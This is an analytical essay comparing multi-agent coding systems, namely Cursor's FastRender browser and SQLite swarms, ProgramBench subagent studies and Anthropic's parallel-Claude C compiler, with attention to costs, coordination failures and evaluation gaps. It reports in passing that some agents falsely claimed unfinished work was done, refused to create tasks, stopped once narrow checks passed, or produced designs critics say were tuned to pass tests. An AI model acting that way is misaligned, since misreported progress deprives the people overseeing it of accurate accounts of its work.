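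The two views make different predictions about time horizons. Suppose a scaffold extends a model's horizon from 4 hours to 6. If the next model has a horizon of 12 hours alone and 18 with the scaffold, the proportional gain is unchanged and the boundary has moved. If the scaffold extends the new model's horizon only to 13 hours, the model has absorbed most of the gain. In both cases, the scaffold could easily seem less useful on a fixed 4-hour task, because the newer model succeeds more often without it. To tell which view is right, researchers would need to test successive models on longer tasks, with and without the same scaffold. Anthropic's demonstrations and Jain's single task do not provide that comparison.

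## A web browser built in a week by planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, tried a much larger hierarchy than any described so far. In January 2026 it announced that hundreds of agents had spent close to a week building a web browser and written over a million lines of code. The browser, FastRender, began in November 2025 as a side project of Wilson Lin, a Cursor engineer. Lin wanted to study how large groups of agents behave and never meant FastRender for everyday use. A browser has many parts that must work together, published standards specify it in detail, and anyone can see whether a page looks right.

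### From one agent to an overloaded manager

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a series of designs, each meant to fix the faults of the one before. The first was a single agent, Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote a detailed plan for a browser and worked through it while Lin repeatedly told it to "keep going". The agent lost track of what it was doing, got stuck on difficult details, and often stopped and claimed success when it was far from finished. It could still write good code in small pieces.

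Lin then had the agent chart the main parts of the work and their dependencies, and manually started other agents on parts that could be done in parallel. They produced more code, but the results were not much better, because the agents could not communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole.

The scaffold did better with newer models. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more precisely, it could build a simple browser without JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. Lin thought a single agent would be "prohibitively slow" at building a complete browser engine, so Cursor set out to learn whether ten times the computing power would produce ten times the useful work. The answer would show how well agents can get through more work in parallel, but not whether a team can do anything that one agent can't.

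Cursor's first team had no hierarchy. Its agents used a shared file to see what the others were doing, choose a task and record their choice. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor added a lock, which lets only one agent change the file at a time. But agents held the lock for too long, did not release it, failed while holding it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three and spent most of their time waiting, and better instructions did not help.

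In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin also describes an attempt to do without locks. Any agent could read the shared file at any time, but its change would fail if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. This was more reliable than locking, but agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent was responsible for a difficult component or for making the whole browser work, so the team worked for long periods without making progress.

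Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. A planner set out the approach and the required results, an executor took charge of the plan and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided afterwards whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. Because all the planning came first, agents that went in an unhelpful direction could not change course until the next round.

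In the following version, the executor also did the planning. It ran continuously and could change its plan without waiting for every worker to finish. Lin also removed the judge. The executor began to sleep at random, stop running agents, write code itself, refuse to create more than a few narrow tasks, and claim that the work was finished. Lin blamed the number of roles it now had: planning, research, assigning tasks, checking on workers, reviewing and merging their code, and deciding when to stop. The success of the next design fits that explanation, but that design changed other things too.

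### Planners that never write code

The final design is a tree of planners and workers. A root planner is responsible for the whole job but does no coding. It can give part of the job to a subplanner, which takes full responsibility for that part and can start subplanners of its own. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code. It doesn't communicate with other workers and has no information about the wider project. It sends its handoff to the planner that requested the task.

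A handoff describes the work done, along with any concerns, unexpected findings and departures from the task, so it is less likely to leave out a detail like the inches in the museum's catalogue. A planner receives each handoff as a new message, even after it has treated its part as finished, and can then fetch the latest code and plan more work. A worker can therefore report a problem to a subplanner, which can pass it on to the root planner, provided each agent treats it as important.

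Lin showed one of these hierarchies in an interview with the software developer Simon Willison, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). The hierarchy was building the browser's support for CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. After 46 hours, it had 9 planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished. For example, one planner handled matching style rules to page elements, and another handled how style sheets define and reuse values.

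The display appears to show about 13.4 billion tokens used by then, or 39 million per task started. METR's larger token budget was 32 million for an entire run. If both figures include text that the model rereads, the average FastRender task used more computation than METR allowed for a full run.

People had already partly divided the work. Cursor split the browser into several streams, each with its own instructions and its own hierarchy of agents on a separate machine. The project's files also included the official web standards, which come as separate documents for styling, page structure and JavaScript. The planners made the finer divisions and seem to have done so well, since Lin told Willison that most commits (saved sets of changes) did not conflict with one another.

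### Drift and the queue for approval

Cursor took several measures to keep agents from drifting. Agents had to rewrite their notes frequently instead of adding to them, which keeps abandoned plans from piling up. They relied on compaction when their context windows filled up. Cursor also reminded them in their instructions to reflect on the goal, and encouraged them to question assumptions and change direction. An instruction like that might have helped Opus 4.5 in METR's test, where it kept to a poor plan.

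In the first account, Lin also credits fresh starts. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle began afresh. Cursor still needed these resets from time to time to combat drift and tunnel vision. In the later account, Lin says Cursor removed the judge before arriving at the final design, so it is unclear which arrangement built most of the browser. Cursor did not report testing the measures separately.

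Cursor also removed an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of every worker's changes and combined them. With hundreds of workers and one integrator, finished work had to queue. If the integrator took one minute per change, it could approve only 60 an hour, however many workers Cursor added. Cursor decided that workers could merge their own changes and resolve conflicts.

Without the integrator, the swarm reached about 1,000 commits an hour at its peak and made about 10 million tool calls in a week. Lin told Willison that around 2,000 agents were running at once. Reported counts range from over one million lines of code in Lin's announcement to over three million in a post by Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell.

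The cost is uncertain. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) cites an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices. At the token rate on the machine Lin showed Willison, 2,000 agents would use only about 0.8 trillion tokens in a week. The estimate may be too high, or it may include earlier runs.

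### Why Cursor accepted errors

Cursor at first required every commit to be completely correct, so a single typo could halt the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to fix unrelated faults, and many agents tried to fix the same fault at once, interfering with each other's work. In the final design, agents could submit changes while something was broken, on the assumption that another agent would soon repair it. Lin reported that the error rate stayed small and steady.

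Even so, a program with a small, steady error rate can be broken almost all the time. Suppose the swarm makes 1,000 commits an hour, one in 100 stops the program from compiling (being translated into a form that a computer can run), and each fault takes 15 minutes to repair. That makes ten new faults an hour, so the code contains 2.5 on average. If they arrive at random, the program compiles only about 8% of the time (e^(−2.5)). If repairs take half an hour, it compiles less than 1% of the time.

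For this reason, Lin suggests keeping a separate version of the code for release. An agent would regularly take a snapshot of the swarm's work and repair it while the other agents kept working.

### A browser that would not compile

When Cursor announced FastRender on 14 January, it provided neither a working snapshot nor build instructions. Truell wrote that the browser "kind of works", and Lin's post included a video of it. Two days later, the developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors. None of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly, and the project's automatic checks were also failing.

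The swarm could make a hundred commits in six minutes at its peak rate, and in less than two hours at its average rate over the three-week research project. The finding fits Lin's description of small errors that agents quickly repair, but it also fits code that had been broken for much longer. In a Hacker News discussion that includes comments by pavlov, one user pieced together reports that the code compiled about an hour before the announcement. Another developer reportedly got it working after two hours of repairs. The 34 errors may also have come from fewer mistakes, since renaming one function can break every line that uses it.

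embedding-shapes suspected that the agents had never tried to compile their code. The activity log that Lin later showed Willison does include compiler checks, so at least by then they were using the most obvious test oracle available.

Lin, replying on Hacker News as wilsonzlin, called the project a "live incubator" for the scaffold and said that the scaffold sometimes left the code incomplete but would eventually get it working. By then, Lin had added a newer version that fixed the build. Other users found signs that a Cursor agent had helped with the repairs, but it is unclear how much of the repair work people did.

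Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that following the new build instructions on 19 January produced a working browser window. Google's home page and Willison's blog were legible and looked mostly correct, with faults such as a huge plus sign near Google's search button. In the interview a few days later, FastRender also loaded Wikipedia and CNN, rather slowly. JavaScript did not work because an agent had switched off the unfinished engine. In July, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* called the browser a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

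### Borrowed parts and a tangled design

Truell had also described FastRender's rendering engine, the part that turns code into a visible page, as "from-scratch". Critics found that the engine used components of Servo, an open-source browser engine, and some dismissed it as a wrapper around Servo. Others who examined the code replied that Servo supplied only a few parts, such as the one that splits HTML into its basic units. The agents also used an outside library, Taffy, for two kinds of page layout.

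In a further reply, wilsonzlin said that the browser's own JavaScript engine had started as a copy of Lin's personal project, but that agents were developing it along with the systems for page structure, text and drawing. One agent had added QuickJS, a ready-made JavaScript engine, to avoid waiting for other agents to finish their work. Lin blamed the instructions for not specifying which libraries to avoid. The instructions for a later run specified them, which solved the problem.

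A self-described browser expert, polyglotfacto, agreed that the agents had done more than connect existing parts, but thought their design could never support a real browser. The HTML standard requires a browser to run short queued jobs after each task, and it counts redrawing the page as a task. The agents' design document did not, so those jobs could run at the wrong time. Polyglotfacto took this as evidence that a person should make the design decisions and review the work, and that a judge agent cannot replace that person.

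Software Improvement Group, which sells a tool for analysing code, also found the structure poor. It rated FastRender 2.1 out of 5 for architecture and 1.3 for maintainability, a maintainability score among the worst 5% of systems it sees. It estimated that human programmers would take about four times as long to make changes as they would in well-built code, though agents might cope better. But Lin also concluded that the architecture of the first, simpler browser was unfit to grow into a full browser.

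In a later run, the agents reorganised the project into many self-contained packages. This left the code badly broken, but within a few days it was converging towards a working state. Recovering from such a change is better evidence of sustained progress than the number of lines of code, because many repairs depend on earlier ones. Lin did not compare the recovery with what a single agent could do.

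### Cursor's other long projects

Cursor also used agents to rewrite part of its own product, replacing Solid with React (two libraries for building user interfaces). Over more than three weeks, the agents added 266,000 lines of code and removed 193,000. The result passed Cursor's automatic tests and early checks but still needed careful review. Because the agents were replacing working software, they had a detailed example to match, and they could probably convert many parts separately. Lin told Willison that the longest uninterrupted run had lasted about a week, so the migration presumably took several runs.

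In another of Cursor's experiments, a single long-running agent made a product's video rendering 25 times faster and added smooth zooming and panning. Cursor had merged this code into the product by the time of the announcement.

### A week of work and a week-long task

Bill Chen of OpenAI described the length of task an AI system can complete by itself as a good sign of its intelligence (Goldman 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). FastRender, however, was still incomplete after its week-long run. The week was how long the whole system ran, and individual workers came and went during that time. The run shows that planners could keep supplying hundreds of workers with tasks without human steering, and that the code did not become unworkable as it grew. That was new, and it supports the claims that a hierarchy can run for longer and do more work in parallel.

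FastRender is much weaker evidence for a longer time horizon. Software Improvement Group calculated that it contained as much code as people would write in about 110 person-years, but a smaller program could do much of the same visible work. embedding-shapes showed this by building another browser in three days with one Codex agent, which also ran on GPT-5.2. Willison (2026) reported in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that this browser had 20,000 lines of code and used no outside Rust libraries, relying on the operating system to draw text and images. It displayed Willison's blog well, apart from a missing image.

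Willison had thought that such a project would need a sophisticated team of agents. Willison later told Imustaskforhelp that the smaller browser had undermined the case for the swarm, and that a compelling example of a swarm was still to come. The comparison is not quite fair to the swarm, because a skilled developer guided the single agent throughout and its browser had no JavaScript engine. It suggests that displaying simple pages does not take a million lines of code or thousands of agents, but it is not evidence that one unguided agent could build a complete browser.

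Cursor's sequence of designs also does not isolate the effect of hierarchy. The lone agent that lost track was Opus 4.5, while the swarm mainly used GPT-5.2, which Lin found much better at staying focused and less likely to stop early. Lin also revised the instructions between runs and thought they mattered more than the model or the scaffold. For instance, planners asked to create "many tasks" created only a few, but were much more ambitious when asked for 20 to 100.

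A fairer test would give GPT-5.2 the final instructions and several weeks to work alone, then score both browsers on the public test suites that browser makers use to check compliance with web standards. Scoring the swarm's code at regular intervals would also show how much of the week's work had improved the browser.

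## SQLite rebuilt from its manual by two generations of swarm

In July 2026, Cursor published a more controlled experiment than its browser experiment. Lin and colleagues gave their swarms the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database engine, and told them to rebuild all of SQLite in the programming language Rust. The agents had no access to the internet, SQLite's source code, its tests, or a copy of SQLite to run. Cursor tried its old swarm and a redesigned one, with the same models and time budget.

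Cursor scored the results with sqllogictest, a suite from the SQLite project with millions of database queries and their correct answers. A query might retrieve every object a museum acquired before 1900, sorted by date, and the new database passes if it returns the right rows. Cursor did not tell the agents about the suite. After each run, people at Cursor also read the code and logs, looking for cheating and for signs that the agents had neglected parts the tests don't cover.

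Cursor graded four combinations of models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did both the planning and the work in one swarm, and Grok 4.5 did both in another. In the other two, Cursor's own cheap model, Composer 2.5, did the work, with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 planning for one and Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 planning for the other.

Accounts of the experiment differ on this list, partly because of the word "solo". The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* applies it to the GPT-5.5 and Grok runs, but both were swarms in which one model played every role. Lin also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", which seems to mean the same thing, since Lin calls the swarm of GPT-5.5 planners and workers "GPT-5.5 alone". Either way, Cursor graded those two runs only informally, so the experiment has no score for a single agent working by itself.

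### The same models in two swarms

After four hours, the new swarm's runs scored between 73% and 85%, and the old swarm's between 11% and 77%. The new swarm did better with every combination of models, and all four of its runs later reached 100%.

The difference was most dramatic with Grok 4.5. The new swarm reached 80% in four hours. Cursor had to pause the old one before it had run for two, because merge conflicts were piling up faster and faster. (A merge conflict arises when two agents change the same piece of code and somebody has to decide how to combine the changes.)

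| Grok 4.5 in both roles | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages (roughly, major components) | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

The old swarm had about one conflict for every commit. If the new one kept the same pace for four hours, it made about 2,000 commits and could have had as many as one conflict for every two commits. Much of the fall in conflicts may therefore come from the new agents making far fewer changes. The old swarm also committed code about 34 times as fast as the browser swarm had at its peak, which suggests that it was not set up quite as it was in January. Lin does not explain the difference.

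The old design did better with stronger planners. The old Fable swarm eventually passed the whole suite, as the new one did, but it wrote 64,305 lines of engine code to the new one's 9,908. With Opus as the planner, the old swarm reached 97% with 19,013 lines and the new one reached 100% with 4,645. In these two cases, better orchestration produced a smaller program sooner but hardly changed the final score. Cursor stopped the old Grok swarm, so we don't know whether it would have recovered.

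Some summaries mix up these runs. *Cursor Agent Swarms* lists the Fable code sizes in the same table as the Grok conflicts, and *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) attributes the 70,000 conflicts to the browser project.

Cursor had also planned to test GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, but its agents fell into "runaway spirals" that Lin had not seen with other models. Lin thinks Sol followed emphatic wording in the instructions too literally. Cursor had no time to rewrite them, so it used GPT-5.5 instead. That was reasonable, but it means the new swarm's perfect record covers only models that worked with its instructions.

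### Decisions made twice

Lin considers "split-brain design" the old swarm's biggest coordination failure. This happens when two planners, unaware of each other, have their workers build the same thing in different ways. Suppose one planner handles sorting query results and another handles indexes, which let a database find rows without reading a whole table. Both need a rule for whether the number 10 comes before the word "nine". If each planner's workers write their own rule, a search that uses the index may miss rows that a full search would find. The three SQL packages in the old Grok run are an example of this duplication.

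Cursor dealt with the problem by changing the planners' instructions. Planners must now make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and ensure that no two branches decide the same question. In the example, the planner above both branches would settle the comparison rule before dividing the job.

Planners that do know about each other can still disagree and take turns undoing each other's changes. To prevent this, agents now record decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a reference to its document. If two documents contradict each other, another agent merges them, and agents can follow the references to the code that has to change. The compiler checks the references, so a broken one is harder to ignore than an ordinary note.

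Cursor also gave the swarm a looser kind of shared memory, the "Field Guide", a folder where agents write down what surprised them so that later agents don't have to rediscover it. Every new agent starts with the guide's index page in its context. The agents choose what to keep, but Cursor limits the number of lines because the models read the page at every step. If 1,000 agents took 50 steps each, a 3,000-token page would add 150 million tokens of reading. Lin calls the early results promising but does not compare runs with and without the guide.

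### Conflicts, breakages and reviews

When two workers made conflicting changes, each would overwrite the other's change or abandon its own instead of stopping to learn what the other was doing. A neutral third agent now resolves these conflicts. That alone could hardly have fixed the old Grok run, which produced about ten conflicts a second, so the new design also had to prevent conflicts.

One way was to keep files small. Files that many agents edit tend to grow because each agent adds a little and none is responsible for the total. In the old Grok run, 1,173 agents worked on the most contested file. Workers can now flag a bloated file, which blocks further commits to it until an outside agent has split it.

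Agents also would not change central code, even when it was necessary. Lin attributes this to habits that models learned from working in codebases with people. The new instructions let an agent make a small change outside its own area if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design then no longer compiles, and each agent that hits the error finds the comment and updates its own part. Learning of a decision through compiler errors involves much less overhead than having agents message one another, but it works only for changes that a compiler can detect.

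Cursor also gave reviewers different amounts of information. Some review agents read a worker's whole record, some only its output, and some only the codebase. Reviewers also ran on different models. An agent that reads a worker's reasoning can find where it went wrong, but may also be persuaded by it. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults, only 9% escape both when their misses are independent, but all 30% do when they miss the same ones. Lin suspects that these layered reviews contributed a lot to the quality of the runs, and notes that they cost much less than the work they check.

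Cursor wrote its own version control system for the new swarm because Git could not keep up. Its peak rate is about 1,000 commits per second. The new Grok run needed only about eight commits per minute in its first two hours, so the system's speed can't explain that run's success, although the system also makes collisions visible early, which may have helped.

Cursor made all these changes together and does not report results with any one of them removed. The experiment is strong evidence that something in the new design helped, at least with Grok 4.5, but it does not show which part.

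### Expensive planners and cheap workers

The Decoder read the cost of each run from Cursor's charts.

| Planner | Workers | Cost | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | 100% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | 100% |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 | Informally |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | 100% |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 | Informally |

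Lin concludes that a large task needs a leading model at only a few points, such as the first division of the work and the main design decisions. Once a good planner has turned those decisions into explicit instructions, a cheaper model can follow them. In the Opus and Composer swarm, the planner produced a small share of the tokens but cost about $930. The workers cost $411 in total, compared with $9,373 for the workers in the GPT-5.5 swarm.

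The Decoder's token counts suggest that a good part of that cost gap came from token use, although The Decoder attributes it almost entirely to the models' prices. The GPT-5.5 swarm used 14.7 billion tokens, 5.7 times as many as the Opus and Composer swarm's 2.6 billion, but its average price per token was only 1.4 times as high (72 cents per million compared with 51). Prices differed more among the workers alone. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so GPT-5.5's workers must have cost roughly three to six times as much per token as Composer's and used about four to eight times as many tokens. The saving from lower token use might not recur in another run.

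A cleaner comparison holds the planner fixed. Replacing Opus workers with Composer cut the cost by almost three quarters, and replacing Fable workers with Composer cut it by almost nine tenths. However, the two expensive runs in these comparisons are the ones Cursor graded only informally.

The scores also can't establish that cheap workers are as good as expensive ones. Every graded run of the new swarm reached the maximum score, so a harder suite might reveal differences that this one couldn't. The four-hour scores vary, but Lin warns against reading much into them because the swarms took different approaches. A swarm that first laid the groundwork for the whole database could score poorly for hours and then improve suddenly.

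The run with the strongest planner, Fable, was not the cheapest either. Fable's price per token is about twice Opus's, but it used so many fewer tokens that its planning cost slightly less. However, its workers used several times as many tokens as the workers under Opus, and cost at least $1,300. Perhaps Fable's shorter plans left more for the workers to work out. With only one run of each, the difference could also be chance.

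All these budgets are far larger than those in most tests of single agents. Even the Opus and Composer swarm used about 80 times the larger token limit in METR's test of Claude Code, and the GPT-5.5 swarm used about 460 times that limit.

Cursor has an interest in the conclusion because it sells software for running fleets of agents, and Composer is its own model. SpaceX bought the company behind Cursor, and Lin also calls Grok 4.5 "our" model. *Cursor Agent Swarms* makes a similar point about Composer but finds the result credible because other developers had independently reached the same view of cheap workers.

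### A database that answers queries

A score of 100% on sqllogictest means that the database returns the right rows, but the swarm may still not have finished SQLite. The suite doesn't test, for example, whether the database survives a crash or what happens when several programs use it at once.

Cursor published the code from the run that used Opus 4.8 throughout, under the name minisqlite. According to *Cursor Rewrites SQLite*, it has about 200,000 lines of Rust and 5,650 tests. Although Cursor had asked for everything in the manual, minisqlite has no command-line program, no way for C programs to use it, and no locks to stop two programs from changing the same database file at once. This was one of the informally graded runs, so the gaps may not be typical of the other four, but the test suite would not have revealed them there either.

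The task was also unusually well suited to a swarm. SQLite's developers had already decided and documented how the database should behave, down to its file format. The Rust compiler also gives agents immediate feedback on many kinds of mistake. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* argues that when a product's requirements are still changing, a swarm would mostly build the wrong thing faster.

Still, the manual describes what a database does, but not how to arrange 10,000 lines of code so that many agents can work on it. The planners had to work that out, and the old Grok run shows they could get it badly wrong. In this respect, the case is better evidence for hierarchy than the Towers of Hanoi, where people supplied the whole strategy.

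### Single agents rebuilding programs

Cursor compared one swarm with another, so its results show how much the quality of orchestration can matter, but not whether a swarm can finish a task that a single agent can't. To test that, Cursor would also have had to give a single Opus 4.8 agent $1,339 to spend and restart it from written notes whenever its context filled up.

The closest published attempts by single agents had tiny budgets. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) tested nine models on rebuilding 200 programs, including SQLite. Each agent received the program's documentation and a copy it could run but not read, which is more than Cursor's swarms had. No model fully reproduced any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the hidden tests on only 3% of the programs. But it spent an average of $3.81 per program, about 1/350 of what Cursor's cheapest run cost,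 and newer models do much better.

Models may remember SQLite's public source code from their training, and *ProgramBench* also offers some evidence on whether such memory helps. Yang and colleagues required agents to use a different language from the original, as Cursor did by asking for Rust instead of C. Scores fell noticeably for two Claude Opus models but rose for all three GPT models, so memory of the original may help some models more than others.

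*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) makes the kind of comparison that Cursor left out, between a single agent and a team, though not on SQLite. OpenAI's Codex attempted 30 randomly drawn *ProgramBench* tasks with and without the ability to start subagents. Subagents raised the average score by 1.2 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.5 with GPT-6 Sol and 4.7 with GPT-6.1 Sol, at about three times the cost. At equal spending, the team was never ahead of the single agent. Two runs of the same setup on the same task typically differed by about 7 points, which is also a reason to be careful with Cursor's single runs.

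The gains were larger on hard tasks. For 16 of these, Lyu and colleagues also tried adding a short instruction to the single agent's prompt. The agent had to run the original program's commands and record the results before writing any code, then check its own program against those results.

| Model | Single agent's score | Gain from subagents | Gain from the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
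| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points | 6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points | −1.5 points |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction achieved three quarters of what subagents did. It raised the cost by half, while subagents almost quadrupled the cost. The single agent had been stopping as soon as its own narrow checks passed. The model's successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, worked twice as long before stopping.

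Lyu and colleagues conclude that the gain from subagents shrinks as models improve, but their evidence is mixed. The GPT-6.1 team did 28 points worse than the single agent on one program, which pulls the team's average down. On the ten hard tasks in the random sample, the median gain grew from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Lin suspects that a swarm's strength comes less from working in parallel than from keeping contexts small, because planners never fill theirs with code and workers never fill theirs with plans. If so, a single agent should also benefit from clearing its context. Lyu and colleagues tested a similar idea on code that a single agent had been working on for 8 to 12 hours. They either let the agent carry on or restarted it with an empty context every three hours. The restarted agents were ahead after the first hour on all three programs, with both models,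 although the final scores were usually close. A new team of subagents starting from the same code improved it sooner, but did no better than the restarted single agent for the same money.

The strongest evidence for using a team comes from one of the three programs, a tool that displays differences between files. GPT-5.6 Sol working alone put all 7,728 lines of its version in one file. The team wrote 22 files and scored 16 points higher, and was still clearly ahead when Lyu and colleagues compared the two at equal cost. But on a compiler, the team scored 20 points lower, partly because its main agent broke code that every input had to pass through.

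A further test, on an interpreter for the programming language Lua, produced the reverse of Cursor's split-brain problem. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a different subagent. Two of those libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent was assigned to provide it. That omission accounts for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed. Cursor's rule that no two branches may decide the same question would not have prevented this, because no agent had decided how the libraries would get that access.

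## A C compiler built by parallel agents without a planner

Cursor's agents made little progress on building a browser until Cursor put planners over them. A few weeks after Cursor announced the browser, sixteen agents at Anthropic wrote a working C compiler with none of them in charge. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes the two-week project, which used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents coordinated mainly through tests, which raises the question of how far tests can replace a planner.

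### Locks and notes in place of a planner

The scaffold is a loop that starts an agent, waits for its session to end, and starts another with an empty context window and the same instructions. Carlini ran sixteen of these loops at once, each with its own copy of the code. He instructed every agent to break the problem into small pieces, work out what to do next, and keep going until the result was perfect. The agents usually picked the next most obvious problem.

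To claim a task, an agent adds a text file named after the task to a shared folder, and this file acts as a lock. If two agents claim the same task, git accepts the first file and rejects the second, and the slower agent chooses another task. An agent that finishes merges the others' changes into its copy, uploads the result and deletes its lock. Agents at Cursor had queued for a lock on one shared file, but here each task has its own lock, so an agent can move to another task without waiting.

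The agents could not message one another. They kept progress files for the next agent, and an agent stuck on a bug often listed the approaches that had failed. No agent set tasks for another, but Carlini gave a few of them ongoing jobs, such as merging duplicated code, criticising the design or making the compiler's output more efficient.

The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of Rust. That is about $10 and 50 lines of code per session. Even if all sixteen agents worked without a break, the average session lasted less than three hours. The run was long because the code, notes and tests preserved the work between these short sessions. At the same pace, one agent would have needed up to 32 weeks to complete as many sessions. Carlini did not test a single agent this way, so the experiment shows that the team saved time, but not that it built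 something one agent couldn't.

The compiler could build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three kinds of processor, as well as SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites that Carlini used. The agents had no internet access. The compiler relied on GCC, an open-source compiler, for one part of starting Linux on x86 processors, and the demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, the project's documentation, describes a later version with its own assembler and linker. Claude wrote all of that documentation except one paragraph, in which a human warns that the rest may contain false claims.

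In an outside test reported in harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), the compiler processed all 2,844 C files in a standard Linux configuration without an error. The files then failed to link into a working kernel because the compiler had incorrectly written some of the information that the linker needs.

### A bug that all sixteen agents met

At first the work was easy to divide, because the test suites contained hundreds of independent failing tests and each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. Then they moved on to the Linux kernel and got stuck. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the other agents' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

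Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC as a test oracle. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it broke, an agent could narrow down the fault by recompiling some of those files with GCC and testing again.

Suppose the kernel has 2,800 files, and 20 of them expose bugs in the new compiler. A build that uses the new compiler for every file always fails, and all sixteen agents are likely to see the same first symptom. If a build uses the new compiler for only 140 random files, it contains one bad file on average and none 36% of the time. When a build fails because of one bad file, an agent can find it by halving the selection seven or eight times. Another agent with its own random 140 files has a 5% chance of including the same bad file,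 so the two will probably work on different bugs.

The method assumes that each file fails independently of the others. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs required an additional kind of search.

The kernel build had looked much like METR's debugging example, a long task that can't be split cleanly. GCC made it possible to split the build, so whether a task divides can depend on the available tools as well as on the task. But this worked only because a correct C compiler already existed. A team writing the first compiler for a new language would have nothing to compare theirs with.

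A person also recognised the stall and found the new way to divide the work. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. For instance, the tests had a quick mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something, but different agents got different samples, so together they still covered all the tests. A planner might have made some of these decisions, but here a person made them before or between the agents' sessions.

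### New features that broke old ones

Near the end, agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini introduced stricter automatic checks to block changes that broke working code. Later attempts to fix the compiler's remaining faults still broke existing features, and Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities. One remaining fault was that the compiler's version of the code x86 processors run when Linux first starts took more than 60 kilobytes. Linux allows only 32, so the agents had the compiler call GCC for that code instead.

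A planner might have helped the agents get further. A test can reveal that a new feature broke an old one, but someone still has to find a design that accommodates both. No agent had authority over the whole design, though one had the job of criticising and restructuring it. The model clearly mattered too, since Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real project. Without a run of Opus 4.6 under a planner, we can't tell whether the lack of a planner or the model's ability limited the result.

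At least some of the compiler's faults came from a lack of tests rather than a lack of management. Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that test compilers with random programs, reports that Claude's compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr reduced failing programs to a few lines each and gave them to a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, to fix the bugs they exposed. After 11 fixes, testing with about 200,000 new programs from each tool found no more mistranslations.

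Chris Lattner, who built the widely used compiler Clang, judged in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that some design choices served to pass tests, and predicted that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite. The small number of fixes suggests that the design was sounder than he thought, at least for the kinds of program the two tools generate.

### What nobody measured

The compiler did worst on qualities its tests did not cover. One agent was responsible for making the compiled programs efficient, yet they ran slower than programs from GCC with all its optimisations switched off. In a test published on harshanu.space, SQLite built with the compiler gave correct answers but took 2 hours and 6 minutes on a set of queries that took 10 seconds with unoptimised GCC. The 737-fold slowdown is a little misleading, because one query took 7,432 of the roughly 7,560 seconds. The others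 took roughly ten times as long as with GCC.

Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, guesses that Claude would have done much better if the tests had counted the instructions each compiled program executed and compared the total with that of the same program compiled by GCC. If so, a way to measure progress towards the goal would have helped more than making an agent responsible for it did.

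A C compiler should also reject faulty programs. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that Claude's compiler misses many errors, although free tests exist for the relevant rules in the C standard. A team that mainly tries to compile working software gets little feedback on whether its compiler catches errors.

### Six agents and a small database

A smaller project from the same month also used locks and a test oracle, but achieved much less. A developer set six agents, two each of Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini, to build a database engine modelled on SQLite. One Claude session wrote the design notes, the outline of the code and a test script. The six agents then worked for about two days, claiming tasks through lock files, and could check their engine's answers against the real SQLite.

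The agents wrote about 19,000 lines, and all 282 of their own tests passed. The developer later tried sqllogictest, the suite that Cursor would use for its swarms, and the engine passed only 64 queries. A single file of that suite has more than 1,000. Most of the failures came from features the agents had never built, such as queries inside other queries.
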